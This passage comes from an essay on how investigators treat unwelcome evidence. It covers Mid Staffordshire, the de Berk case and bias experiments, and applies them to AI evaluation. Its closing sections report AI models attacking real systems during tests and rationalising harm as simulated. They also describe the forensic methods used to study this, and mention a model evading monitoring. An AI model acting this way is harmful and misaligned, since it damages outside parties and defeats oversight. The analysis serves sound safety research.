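The size of the effect also made the explanation plausible. Straight Statistics' *The coding maze* reports that a hospital using 2.5 codes per patient typically scored about 15 to 20 points higher than one using 5.5 to 6, although individual hospitals varied widely. Mid Staffordshire's coding really was poor. The Healthcare Commission, then the regulator of English hospitals, expected many high-mortality alerts to result from data errors, and it often closed them after a hospital explained the figures.

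The managers had a reasonable hypothesis, but they put most of their effort into confirming it. In June 2007, they planned to review the notes of every patient who had died in the previous financial year to check the coding. They could have used the same notes to check whether the patients had received proper care. When the Healthcare Commission later reviewed the notes of 30 patients who had died, it found at least one unsatisfactory element of treatment or monitoring in many of the cases.

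The Healthcare Commission's *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) also compared crude death rates, which are not adjusted for diagnosis and so do not depend on the quality of coding. The rates for emergency patients were significantly high in all three years it examined. Crude rates can mislead because a hospital with older or sicker patients will have more deaths, but the standardised ratio, which allows for age, was also high. To explain both results without poor care, the managers would have needed another cause besides bad coding.

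Another of the Commission's calculations is less persuasive. Between July 2007 and March 2008, the trust set off seven mortality alerts, and the Commission put the chance that all of them were false alarms at about one in a thousand or less. This is good evidence against bad luck but weaker evidence against bad coding, because a single coding problem could set off many alerts.

Outsiders had the figures and still accepted the coding explanation. The regional health authority met the managers in May 2007 and was reassured. All five trusts it met about their high ratios named coding as a significant factor, which made the explanation look more credible. The authority then commissioned university researchers to examine the ratio. Digital Health's *Indicators and placards* (2013) describes the guide's publisher, the regulator and the managers as stuck in arguments about what the statistic meant.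 The dispute was real, but someone could have visited the emergency department before it was settled.

The trust had a strong incentive to favor the coding explanation. It was applying for foundation trust status, which gives a hospital more independence from government, and it received that status in early 2008. Poor care would have threatened the application far more than poor record-keeping. The regional authority supported the application without mentioning the mortality figures.

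The Healthcare Commission began a full investigation in March 2008. It said that the trust's replies had lacked the detail to support the claim about coding, and that local people were complaining about their care. Its investigators interviewed over 300 people and found that receptionists with no clinical training were making the first assessment of emergency patients. In the unit where emergency patients went next, nurses caring for patients on heart monitors had not learned to read the monitors, which were sometimes off. The first of the inquiries led by the barrister Robert Francis, covered in Digital Health's *Mid Staffs report demands stats overhaul* (2010), backed the Commission's findings.

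### The dispute over the mortality ratio

The coding explanation failed at Mid Staffordshire, but that did not settle what the ratio can measure. The trust's ratio for 2005/06 ranged from 114 to 127, depending on when and how analysts calculated it. Newspapers claimed that 1,200 patients had died unnecessarily, though the London Review of Books' *rigging the death rate* remarks that it isn't clear how they arrived at this total. It probably comes from a calculation that the trust had 1,197 more deaths than expected over twelve years. The expected number is based on average results elsewhere. As Full Fact's *How many people died "unnecessarily" at Mid Staffs?* explains, a ratio of 125 means 25% more deaths than at a similar trust. It does not identify any death that better care would have prevented. Someone has to read the patients' notes to do that, and reviewers often disagree.

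Coding can also make a hospital look better than it is. Dr Foster's 2009 guide placed Mid Staffordshire in the top ten for quality of care, the same year the Commission published its findings. *Patient coding and the ratings game* attributes such flattering results partly to changes in how hospitals assigned codes. Straight Statistics adds that Dr Foster's ratios fell by 7% across England in one year, while the number of hospital deaths did not fall.

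The critics were therefore right that coding could distort the ratio, but this did not explain away what was happening in Stafford. Brian Jarman, who devised the ratio, regards it as a prompt for further inquiry. The regulator first became worried about Mid Staffordshire because of the ratio, and complaints from patients helped persuade it to investigate. The numbers were useful there, even though Francis concluded that "people must always come before numbers". The ratio is much less suitable for ranking hospitals, because nobody then checks whether a good score reflects good care.

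### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

Lucia de Berk was a nurse at a Dutch children's hospital. Her colleagues gossiped for months about her difficult childhood and striking personality. Hospital officials then reviewed the deaths and resuscitations on her shifts and labelled eight suspicious, according to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022). Investigators linked her to more deaths at two other hospitals where she had worked. A court sentenced her to life imprisonment in 2003. The appeal court upheld the sentence in 2004, counting seven murders and three attempted murders.

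At the trial, the criminologist Henk Elffers testified that an innocent nurse would have had a 1 in 342 million chance of being on duty for so many incidents. He had calculated a p-value for each hospital, meaning the probability of at least that many incidents on her shifts if incidents fell at random, and multiplied the three p-values together.

Multiplying p-values exaggerates the evidence, because each is at most 1 and the product shrinks with every hospital added. A nurse with an ordinary p-value of 0.5 at each of 20 hospitals would have a product of about one in a million. The standard correction is to calculate the probability of getting a product at least as small as the one observed. For three independent p-values with product *k*, this probability is *k*(1 − ln *k* + (ln *k*)²/2). The correction turns 1 in 342 million into about 1 in 1.6 million, so the coincidence would still have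 looked extraordinary.

Assuming that all nurses face the same risk caused a larger error. Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) point out in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* that the calculation treated an incident on de Berk's shift as just as likely as one on any other nurse's. But some nurses work more nights, look after sicker patients, or are quicker to call for help. In *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) allowed the risk to vary between nurses and applied their model to Elffers's data. The probability rose to about 1 in 49. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* puts it as high as 1 in 25.

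If the probability is 1 in 49, about 20 in every 1,000 innocent nurses would have a record like de Berk's. Nurses who murder their patients are far rarer, so the roster alone could not make her guilt likely. A smaller probability would not make it likely either if investigators had searched enough nurses to find such a record. The probability that an innocent nurse would have such a record is also easy to mistake for the probability that a nurse with such a record is innocent, and the two can differ enormously.

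The most serious problem was in the counting. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts classified incidents as inexplicable, and therefore suspicious, explicitly because de Berk had been present. Suppose a ward has 16 ambiguous collapses, and a nurse who works half the shifts is present for eight of them. If reviewers call her eight suspicious and the other eight natural, every suspicious collapse will have occurred on her shifts. A statistician who sees only the totals will calculate a 1 in 256 probability of this happening by chance, even though collapses were no more common on her shifts than on others. A better formula cannot correct counts made this way. The estimate of 1 in 49 used the same counts, so it may also overstate the evidence against de Berk.

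The appeal judges said they had not relied on statistical calculations, but Gill and colleagues argue that the verdict still depended on an intuition that the coincidence was very improbable. The verdict also depended on what the court called chain evidence. After toxicology tests seemed to show that de Berk had poisoned one patient, the court accepted weaker evidence for the other deaths. *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007) notes that nobody had seen her harm anyone.

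This structure made the whole case depend on one death. After the conviction, academics challenged the statistics, and new medical evidence undermined the toxicology. According to *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*, the medical evidence was the key to her exoneration. A court retried the case in 2010 and acquitted her, seven years after her first conviction.

The same work describes her as a natural scapegoat for mistakes in a failing hospital department. That is an interpretation, but it suggests how an alarming explanation can be convenient for some of the people who adopt it. Calling the police is damaging and embarrassing for a hospital, but an accusation of murder can spare the rest of the department from questions about its own care.

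### Comparing the three cases

Each explanation made at least one prediction that could have turned out to be false.

| Adopted explanation | A prediction that could have failed | What the record contained |
|---|---|---|
| Food handlers contaminated the salads in The Dalles | Salads made by the same staff would also make banquet guests ill | The team heard of no illness among banquet guests |
| Poor coding raised Mid Staffordshire's ratio | Death rates that do not use the codes would be normal | Crude rates for emergency patients were high for three years |
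| De Berk murdered her patients | Reviewers who did not know who was on duty would still find her incidents suspicious | Several experts had used her presence to classify incidents |

In The Dalles, investigators ran many tests and openly reported the awkward results, but they never found a test that could distinguish an accident from sabotage. Managers at Mid Staffordshire tested whether coding was poor, but they needed to know whether anything else was wrong. In the de Berk case, the experts' method didn't allow a fair test because suspicion had already shaped the data.

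None of these mistakes required self-interest. The CDC had no obvious stake in blaming food handlers for the Oregon outbreak, and its familiarity with ordinary outbreaks is enough to explain its mistake. At Mid Staffordshire and in the Dutch hospital, however, the adopted explanation protected influential people, so removing conflicts of interest would probably have helped more there than in Oregon.

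Outsiders saw important data in all three cases, and sometimes read it better than the people in charge. Weaver had obtained the outbreak figures from the health authorities, and the statisticians who defended de Berk could rework the roster data used to convict her. But their arguments had limited effect until someone found a different kind of evidence. This was the informants and the vial in the outbreak, what the inspectors saw on the wards at Mid Staffordshire, and the reassessment of a supposed poisoning in the de Berk case. Access to the data was most useful when it gave somebody a reason to look for more. As with the AI companies' reports, we can't tell from these cases how often first explanations are right.

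### How far the comparison with AI holds

A true but partial explanation can mislead an AI team in the same way. Coding at Mid Staffordshire was poor, and the port sweep at OpenAI did come from a cybersecurity test, but in both cases people found a real cause for part of the anomaly and stopped looking for others. In the outbreak in The Dalles, infected handlers might have explained how the bacteria spread but not where they came from. Similarly, the accidental internet connection described in Anthropic's July 2026 statement explained only part of what Claude did.

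The de Berk case is a warning for teams that already suspect a model. Reviewers who know that a transcript comes from a model with a reputation for deception may classify an ambiguous action as sabotage when they would have called it a mistake in another model. The team will then count more sabotage by the suspected model and treat the count as confirmation. To avoid this, the team can define sabotage before counting, remove the model's name from the transcripts and mix in transcripts from other models. Dutch investigators could similarly have hidden the staff rosters from the medical experts.

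The comparison is weaker on baselines. The Healthcare Commission could compare Mid Staffordshire with other English hospitals that recorded deaths in a common format. AI companies use different tests and record different events, so a company can often compare a model only with its own older models. Death is also a much clearer event than an "unauthorised action", although the de Berk case shows that even deaths are hard to count when reviewers must decide which are suspicious.

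The greatest difference between these cases and AI evaluation is that an AI team can run the model again. The Dutch court could not test whether a patient would have died with another nurse on duty, so it had to infer the answer from a roster. The CDC had to rely on chance to find banquets where the same food had been served in different conditions. An AI team can restart an agent from just before the anomaly, close the network route or clarify the instruction, and repeat this hundreds of times. Because it can create such comparisons whenever it needs them, it has less excuse for an explanation that rests on argument alone.

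Reruns also have limits. A thousand reruns from one transcript reveal a lot about that situation but little about others. The model's awareness that it is being evaluated can distort the results, and a team cannot safely restore some original conditions, such as a live connection to another company's servers. The team also needs to have kept the right version of the model and a full record of what the model saw, much as the laboratory in Oregon needed the outbreak strain before it could match the vial to it.

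A false alarm about an AI model also usually does less harm than a wrongful conviction like de Berk's. A team that wrongly suspects a model can pause it and resume later, whereas de Berk spent years in prison. A company can therefore reasonably open an investigation on much weaker evidence than a court should need to convict, as long as it does not treat the decision to investigate as evidence of what it will find.

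## Experiments on how people treat unwelcome results

Each case so far happened only once, so nobody can know how the same people would have judged the same evidence if it had suited them. Psychologists can make that comparison by giving people identical evidence, varying whether it is welcome, and seeing whether their judgements differ. Other researchers have watched scientists deal with surprises at work, which is less controlled but closer to what an AI team does.

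### Seven responses to an anomaly

Chinn and Brewer (1993), in *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition*, classified how scientists and science students respond to data that contradict a theory they hold. They identified seven responses from the history of science and classroom studies. People give up the theory in only one of them. The AI examples below are invented and again involve the agent that requested a missing library from an outside address. The theory in these examples is the team's belief that the agent respects limits on its access.

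| Response | Example from Chinn and Brewer | Invented AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | Palaeontologists at a conference on mass extinctions never mentioned the iridium that Luis Alvarez had taken as evidence of a meteor impact | Nobody opens the transcript, because the agent passed |
| Reject the data | Most astronomers at first blamed Galileo's telescope for what he saw through it | "The network log must be wrong" |
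| Exclude the data from the theory's scope | For decades, theorists could treat the jiggling of tiny particles in liquid as another field's problem | "That's one for the security team" |
| Hold the data in abeyance | Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's mechanics, and assumed that a Newtonian solution would turn up | The team files a ticket to look into it after release |
| Reinterpret the data | Some scientists accepted the iridium but argued that it had seeped down from the limestone above | The agent sent the request, but took the address for a local server |
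| Change the theory at its edges | An opponent of Galileo accepted that the moon had mountains, but placed them inside a perfect crystal sphere | "It respects limits, except when a library is missing" |
| Change the theory | Chemists gave up phlogiston for oxygen, one by one | The team concludes that the agent works around limits, and reconsiders the release |

*An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (Chinn and Brewer, 1998) found general support for this list but added an eighth response, in which people say they are unsure whether the data are valid.

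Some of these responses are much easier to prove wrong than others. If the team says that the network log is wrong, a colleague can inspect the log immediately. But no one can disprove a promise to look into the result after release, or a decision not to open the transcript. So a team that rejects a result for a stated reason is in a better position than one that quietly puts off investigating it, even if the reason is bad.

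People often reject results without a reason, though. Chinn and Brewer describe a 1982 study by Pickering and Monts in which chemistry undergraduates obtained correct results that contradicted their beliefs. Of the students, 45% said the data were in error, and nearly half of that group only gave a vague explanation or asserted that something had gone wrong.

Warning people that data may contain errors can encourage them to dismiss unwelcome results. Gorman (1986) asked people to discover a rule and told them that any data contradicting their hypothesis had a 20% chance of being wrong. They often rejected the contradictory data, apparently assuming it was part of the faulty 20%. An AI team that knows how often evaluation harnesses fail can easily do the same, even though the failure rate doesn't show whether a particular result is faulty.

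Expertise can also make it easier to reject unwelcome results. When Chinn and Brewer gave undergraduates a laboratory simulation that conflicted with the meteor theory of the dinosaurs' extinction, one replied that a small rock in a laboratory could not represent the earth's atmosphere, spin and gravity. That objection is fair, but the more people know, the more fair objections they can find, and the engineer who built a harness can probably list dozens of ways it might have failed.

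People also tend to keep a theory until they have a plausible replacement. Most geologists resisted continental drift until plate tectonics supplied a mechanism for it. Similarly, a team that can't think why its agent would try to get around a limit may keep blaming the harness longer than the evidence justifies.

### Harsher scrutiny of unwelcome evidence

The best-known experiment is by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979). *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2020) describes its design and results in detail. Lord, Ross and Lepper surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and selected 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. They saw each study's result first, then its method, some criticisms and the researchers'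 replies. They rated how well each study was conducted, from −8 to 8.

Supporters of capital punishment rated the study that found a deterrent effect 3.1 points higher than the study that did not, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. Lord, Ross and Lepper varied which research method was paired with each finding, so a difference in quality between the methods is unlikely to explain the ratings.

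The students dismissed the unwelcome study only after reading its details and criticisms. After reading just the result, supporters of capital punishment reported moving 0.7 points against it. Once they had read the details and criticisms, they reported that the same study had moved them 0.7 points in favour. Opponents showed the same reversal with the study they disliked. Chinn and Brewer suggest that the students could not think of methodological objections by themselves, but used the criticisms once someone had supplied them. AI evaluators can usually think of such objections themselves.

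Lord, Ross and Lepper also concluded that mixed evidence pushes opposing groups further apart, but this claim has held up much less well. Guess and Coppock ran an exact replication with 118 people and got very similar ratings of the two studies, with differences of 3.2 points among supporters and −2.8 among opponents. But they object that the original had no control condition. Every student read the same mixed evidence, so the experiment could not measure the evidence's effect on their opinions.

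Guess and Coppock therefore randomly assigned nearly 700 people, including those 118, to read different amounts of evidence on each side. People's beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence, whatever they had believed before. Among people with moderate views, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study against it lowered belief by about the same amount. Earlier replications that compared attitudes before and after, instead of asking people how much their attitudes had changed, also did not find the groups moving apart.

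So people rate a study lower when they dislike its result, but still learn something from it. I expect the same in a release meeting, where five people may agree that a test was badly built while each leaves a little more worried. A team that records only its verdict on the test will lose that information, so it could also ask each person separately how likely they now think it is that the model has a problem.

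Later experiments on politics show the same unequal scrutiny. Ditto et al. (2018), in *At Least Bias is Bipartisan*, pooled 51 experiments in which people judged matched information that either supported or conflicted with their politics. The average correlation between political agreement and a better rating was 0.245, which means that agreement accounts for about 6% of the variation in ratings. Liberals (0.235) and conservatives (0.255) hardly differed. The effect is modest, and many people in these experiments must have judged fairly.

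Critics have questioned whether such results show bias, since people with good reasons for a belief ought to be suspicious of a study that contradicts it. One reply from Ditto et al. (2019), in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, is that laypeople also consider these studies demonstrations of bias, but laypeople's agreement doesn't settle whether the suspicion is rational.

Ditto and Lopez (1992) studied how much evidence people want before they accept bad news. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, they told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency and had them put saliva on a test strip. Some participants heard that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they did not. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour.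 Participants for whom an unchanged strip was bad news waited longer before accepting the result, and more of them repeated the test. They may have had reason to doubt the result, because they presumably felt well.

Rerunning an evaluation only when the result is bad can hide a real fault, even if nobody means to hide it and each rerun looks like extra care. Suppose a batch of runs reveals a real fault half the time. If the team accepts every good batch, reruns every bad one once and goes by the latest result, it will record the fault only a quarter of the time.

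### Scientists in their own laboratories

Results from experiments with students may not generalize to professionals who see surprises every week. For *How scientists think*, Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories and recorded their weekly meetings. He and his student Lisa Baker coded the findings from four meetings at one of the laboratories. Of 70 findings, 22 were expected, 18 were unexpected, and 30 came from exploratory work in which the scientists had made no prediction. In a later summary in *The Biology Of Physics*, Dunbar reported that over half of the findings across the laboratories were unexpected.

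The scientists took these surprises seriously. Dunbar counted 176 exchanges about unexpected findings and 23 about expected ones. Ten of the unexpected findings contradicted the scientists' hypotheses, and eight of those led to new hypotheses. He saw little attempt to explain them away. However, the scientists did ignore surprises that came early in a project and affected only a minor assumption, such as one about getting the experiment to work.

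A later analysis by Dunbar's group is less flattering to the scientists, who usually blamed the method at first and accepted the finding after seeing it repeatedly. The two accounts are compatible if blaming the method led the scientists to repeat the experiment. In that case, it did little harm, because the next result could prove them wrong.

There are two reasons not to expect the same of an AI company. First, Dunbar chose his laboratories because eminent scientists ran them, and the detailed coding covered only four meetings in one laboratory. Second, a surprise is often good news for a biologist because it may lead to a discovery, but it mostly means delay for a team testing a model just before release.

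Woo and Walsh (2025), in *The Cycle of Doubt*, observed everyday problems in two materials science laboratories at an American university over two years. When scientists failed to produce data, they tended to blame themselves first, rather than a published technique or a collaborator's materials. This modesty protects the accepted theory just as well as arrogance would. Woo and Walsh warn that it can delay the discovery that earlier research was false.

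Some of the scientists ran small extra experiments just to find out what had gone wrong. Colleagues who used the same materials and instruments were the most helpful, but the scientists did most of their troubleshooting alone. Woo and Walsh leave open whether the scientists thought their problems were too specific to share or worried about looking incompetent. Either reason could apply in AI testing, where the person who maintains a harness may fix an oddity without telling anyone.

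### Forensic examiners and irrelevant context

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. They said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly declared a match after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but asked the examiners to ignore that and judge the prints for themselves. Three now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one still called them a match.

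Five people is a tiny sample, and the suggestion was unusually strong. Dror and Charlton (2006) followed up with six examiners and subtler hints, such as that the suspect had confessed. The examiners changed 4 of 24 earlier decisions with these hints and 2 of 24 without them. The difference is in the expected direction but far too small to rule out chance. Examiners do not always agree with themselves even without hints, so some of the changes would have happened anyway.

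Dror and Hampikian (2011) tested whether knowing the background of a case affects how analysts interpret DNA evidence. In a real rape case, analysts who knew the background had concluded that a suspect could not be excluded as a contributor to a mixed sample. The researchers gave the same data, without the background, to 17 other analysts. Twelve excluded the suspect, four found the data inconclusive, and one agreed with the original conclusion. The original analysts worked at a different laboratory, so differences in practice may explain part of the disagreement.

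Not every study has found an effect. Hall and Player (2008) gave 70 British fingerprint examiners the same poor-quality print, telling some that it came from a murder and others a forgery. Many in the murder group felt that the case details had affected them, but the two groups reached similar conclusions. A review by Cooper and Meterko (2019) found that information about the suspect or the crime had influenced conclusions in 9 of the 11 studies that tested for it. The risk of bias seems greatest when the evidence is ambiguous and the context points to a particular answer.

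A colleague who asks for a second opinion on an AI transcript often suggests to the reviewer what to find, for example by saying "Looks like a harness fault, can you confirm?" or "I think it's scheming."

### When extra scrutiny is reasonable

People have good reason to doubt surprising results, which are often wrong. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller, who estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95% of the time. Scientists also regard scepticism as a duty. MacCoun's (1998) review of bias in the use of research lists it among the classic norms of science.

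A simple calculation shows how far the defence goes. Suppose a team thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent has a tendency to evade limits. Its test would flag such an agent 80% of the time, and would flag a sound agent 10% of the time because of harness faults. If the test raises a flag, the chance that the agent really has the tendency is

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 30%

The flag is still more likely to be a fault than a real problem, so the team is right to check the harness. But a real problem is now six times as likely as before, which is a reason to keep investigating. A rule that is right 95% of the time, like Muller's, doesn't help a team whose job is to find the other 5%.

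Scrutiny is unfair when a team applies it only to unwelcome results, because harness faults can hide real failures as well as create false ones. Suppose an agent behaves badly in 20 runs out of 100, but faults make five of those look good and five good runs look bad. The raw count is still 20. If the team investigates only the runs that look bad, it will remove the five false ones and report 15, which is too low even though each correction was accurate.

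It is therefore reasonable to check a result more carefully because it is surprising, but not because it is unwelcome. These motives are hard to tell apart when a team expects good news, because a bad result is then both surprising and unwelcome. A suspiciously good score helps distinguish them because it is surprising but welcome. If the team investigates a sudden jump in safety scores as thoroughly as it would a sudden drop, surprise is probably the motive.

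### Remedies that researchers have tested

Researchers have tried several ways to get people to scrutinize welcome and unwelcome results more evenly. They tested these methods mostly on students, scientists and doctors, so any benefit to AI evaluators has to be inferred from other fields.

**Considering the opposite.** Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) repeated the capital punishment experiment with new instructions. They asked some students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, and others to consider at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had produced the opposite result. The appeal to objectivity made no real difference, but considering the opposite removed most of the bias. Guess and Coppock's complaint about the missing control condition matters less here, because this experiment compares groups given different instructions.

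Asking people to argue against a judgement has some support among professionals too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked car experts to value a used car after hearing a suggested price. The suggested price influenced them less if they first had to give reasons against it. But in a hindsight study by Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), people who had to list ten ways events could have turned out differently became more convinced that the outcome had been inevitable, apparently because they found it hard to think of ten. The evidence is fairly good for single judgements in a laboratory and thin for teams with a deadline. Still, a team can quickly ask whether it would trust the harness if the agent had behaved well.

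**Having to justify a judgement.** Kunda (1990), a review of motivated reasoning, describes an experiment in which people who expected to defend their judgements to their peers chose more careful strategies. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) later concluded that having to justify a judgement works best when people don't know what their audience wants to hear, because those who know tend to say it. It is therefore less likely to help when an evaluator has to justify a finding to a manager known to want the release.

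Physicists sometimes use blind analysis, in which a program hides the result by adding a secret number to the measurements or scrambling the labels. The analysts look for faults, decide which data to exclude and settle on their corrections before they see the real result. This prevents them from hunting for errors until the answer looks right and then stopping. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt the practice.

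The case for blinded analysis rests largely on reasoning and on experience in physics, rather than on controlled tests. One partial test comes from a project in which 120 teams analysed the same data about religion and well-being. Sarafoglou and colleagues (2023) found that teams working on blinded data departed from their plans less often than teams that had registered a plan in advance. Fewer departures do not necessarily mean more accurate answers.

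The evidence for blinding the people who judge outcomes is stronger. Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 clinical trials in which some assessors knew which treatment a patient had received and others did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. An AI team could use blinding by having someone who hasn't seen what the agent did decide from system records which runs had a harness fault.

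**Withholding irrelevant context.** Forensic laboratories can have a case manager read the whole file and pass on only what an examiner needs. Dror and others recommend that examiners analyse the print from the crime scene and write down what they see before looking at the suspect's. The experiments above support these practices reasonably well, since they compare judgements made with and without the extra information. Showing that the practices make real casework more accurate is much harder, because laboratories seldom learn the true answer. Deciding what is irrelevant is also difficult with AI. Hiding the model's name from a reviewer is safe enough, but hiding the instructions the model received would make some transcripts impossible to judge.

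**Registering predictions in advance.** Researchers who publish their predictions before collecting data can't change them unnoticed afterwards. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. They found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 57% of the 30 trials published before 2000, compared with 8% of the 25 published later, when registration had become standard. In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of papers that journals had accepted based on the study plan alone.

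These differences are large, but neither comparison was randomized. Trials changed in other ways around 2000, and psychologists may choose the registered format for riskier ideas. Registration also can't cover an anomaly nobody foresaw. But once an anomaly appears, a team can write down what each explanation predicts before rerunning the agent, including which result would make it abandon the harness-fault explanation.

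## Experiments on models that test an explanation

Once a team has written down what each explanation predicts, it can rerun the model under changed conditions to see which predictions fail. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, by the researchers who ran the DeepSeek R1 experiment, uses the term "model forensics" for this work, which aims to find out whether a harmful act was knowing misalignment or an honest mistake.

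The remedy depends on why the model acted as it did. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was only trying to make a program run faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should prevent a repeat. If it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive measures.

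### Four methods and their weaknesses

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of the attacks that Claude models carried out during tests combined four methods and listed the weaknesses of each.

Investigators usually start by reading the chain of thought, because it can suggest explanations they might not have thought of. For example, when Claude Opus 4.5 invented web search results in a test, it seemed to be deceiving people. A closer look showed that it had mistaken the test material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads. Few people would have guessed this from the behaviour alone. But the chain of thought doesn't record everything that influences a model, and its account of why the model acted may be wrong.

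Investigators can also question the model by cutting a transcript short, inserting a question from a person and collecting many answers. The wording matters a great deal, and "What's going on?" often gets a different answer from "Are you connected to the real internet?" Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not cover one. It is hard to tell whether the second question revealed what the model already thought or led it to a new conclusion.

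In resampling, investigators edit what the model sees at a chosen point, run it again many times from there and count how often it still takes the harmful action. If removing a detail changes the count, the behaviour depended on that detail. This test does not rely on the model's account of itself. Its main weakness is that the model resumes in the middle of its own earlier misconduct, so it may just be continuing what it had already started. Investigators also have to simulate the replies of outside systems, and an imperfect simulation can change how the model behaves.

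The fourth method is to examine the model's internal activity. One of Anthropic's tools turns this activity into a paragraph of English, and another measures how closely the activity resembles what usually precedes a given word. The first tool's paragraphs can include invented details and the second tool produces only single-word scores, so Anthropic treats a finding as meaningful when both tools indicate the same idea.

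Anthropic trusts the chain of thought and the model's answers most, because researchers have the most experience with them. That is reasonable for many questions, but less so when researchers suspect that the model rationalizes what it does, because its reasoning and answers would then contain the same rationalizations. Comparisons between edited transcripts are less vulnerable to this problem. They are also less vulnerable to errors by the language models Anthropic used to classify its results, because a classifier that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

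### Why a test must separate the rival explanations

A result can be striking and still be useless as evidence. Suppose a team thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that an anomaly has a benign cause, which puts the probability of misalignment at 10%. A new result changes the odds of misalignment as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the model is misaligned ÷ chance of the result if the cause is benign)

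Suppose the probability of misalignment is 10% before the experiment. If the result would occur 60% of the time under either misalignment or a benign cause, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 10%. If it would occur 40% of the time under misalignment and 10% under a benign cause, the ratio is 4. The odds of misalignment then rise from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. A second, independent result of the same strength would raise it to 64%.

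A negative result from the same test is weaker evidence. It would occur 60% of the time if the model were misaligned and 90% of the time if the anomaly had a benign cause, so it lowers the probability of misalignment only from 10% to 7%.

One of Anthropic's results has a ratio close to 1. When Mythos 5 told researchers that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated, the tool that puts internal activity into words repeatedly described 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) as rationalisations, with descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos 5 was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool might have produced the same description for a model that sincerely believed its argument.

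It would help to know whether the methods can tell the explanations apart. The forensics researchers have tried creating two cases that look identical from outside. In both, an assistant should repay a friend but sends the money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. In one case, the assistant has secret instructions to pay the wrong person. In the other, researchers have changed the address everywhere in the material the assistant reads, so it makes an honest mistake. An investigator who cannot distinguish these cases should not be confident in their explanation of a real one.

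### What changed Mythos 5's behaviour

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry while writing that it was in a simulation. If it sincerely believed this and attacked for that reason, better evidence that the registry was real should have made it less willing to attack.

In the incident described earlier, fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the results the original had received to be signs of a real system, but the original clearly read them that way in only about 1% of its actions. The model could therefore recognise the evidence. However, the copies saw each result in isolation, while the original's instructions said it had no internet access. That instruction gave it some reason to take an authentic-looking web page for a good imitation.

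That excuse gets weaker as evidence accumulates. Suppose Mythos 5 began 95% sure that everything was simulated, and each result was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Five independent results would raise the probability of a real system from 5% to 63%. The actual results were not independent, because a simulation good enough to fake one result could probably fake the next. Still, the run lasted 1,881 actions, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

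Mythos 5's stated belief about the effects of its actions also became less accurate. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, it said they might in about 88% of answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400.

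Anthropic then edited the evidence and reran the model from points before and after harmful decisions.

| Change to the transcript | Effect on what Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificates | About 45% of reruns still went beyond the test environment at the point where it chose its plan, much the same as without the signs |
| A line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica | No uploads by the original route, but 22% of reruns looked for a simulated way to upload the package |
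| A reminder that only named systems were in scope, placed last | 90% of reruns stopped |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | 40% of reruns stopped |

The signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model noted that it might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with the attack about as often. In one rerun it wrote that the registry looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". A model that attacked only because it thought nobody could get hurt should have become more hesitant, so this result counts against the explanation that the model made a sincere mistake.

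The result with the unambiguous line counts against the opposite extreme, that the model is indifferent to real harm, because an indifferent model would have uploaded the package anyway. Together, the two results fit a model that keeps going as long as it can find an interpretation that permits its plan, which is roughly what Anthropic means by biased reasoning. The model would usually have followed the reminder, but a few turns of its own activity weakened the reminder's effect, which suggests that momentum also played a part.

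Anthropic resampled the other incidents and found different causes. Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was a real company, and adding a registration record for the business made almost no difference. The model took some action against the target in 69% of reruns without the record and 67% with it. A banner saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages or data. A firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. These results support the view that Opus 4.7 thought it had permission.

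The internal research model had attacked a stranger's system after its own target shut down. Its behavior depended heavily on whether it was allowed to quit. When Anthropic rewrote the instructions to let it abandon a broken task without penalty, it quit every time within four turns of losing its target.

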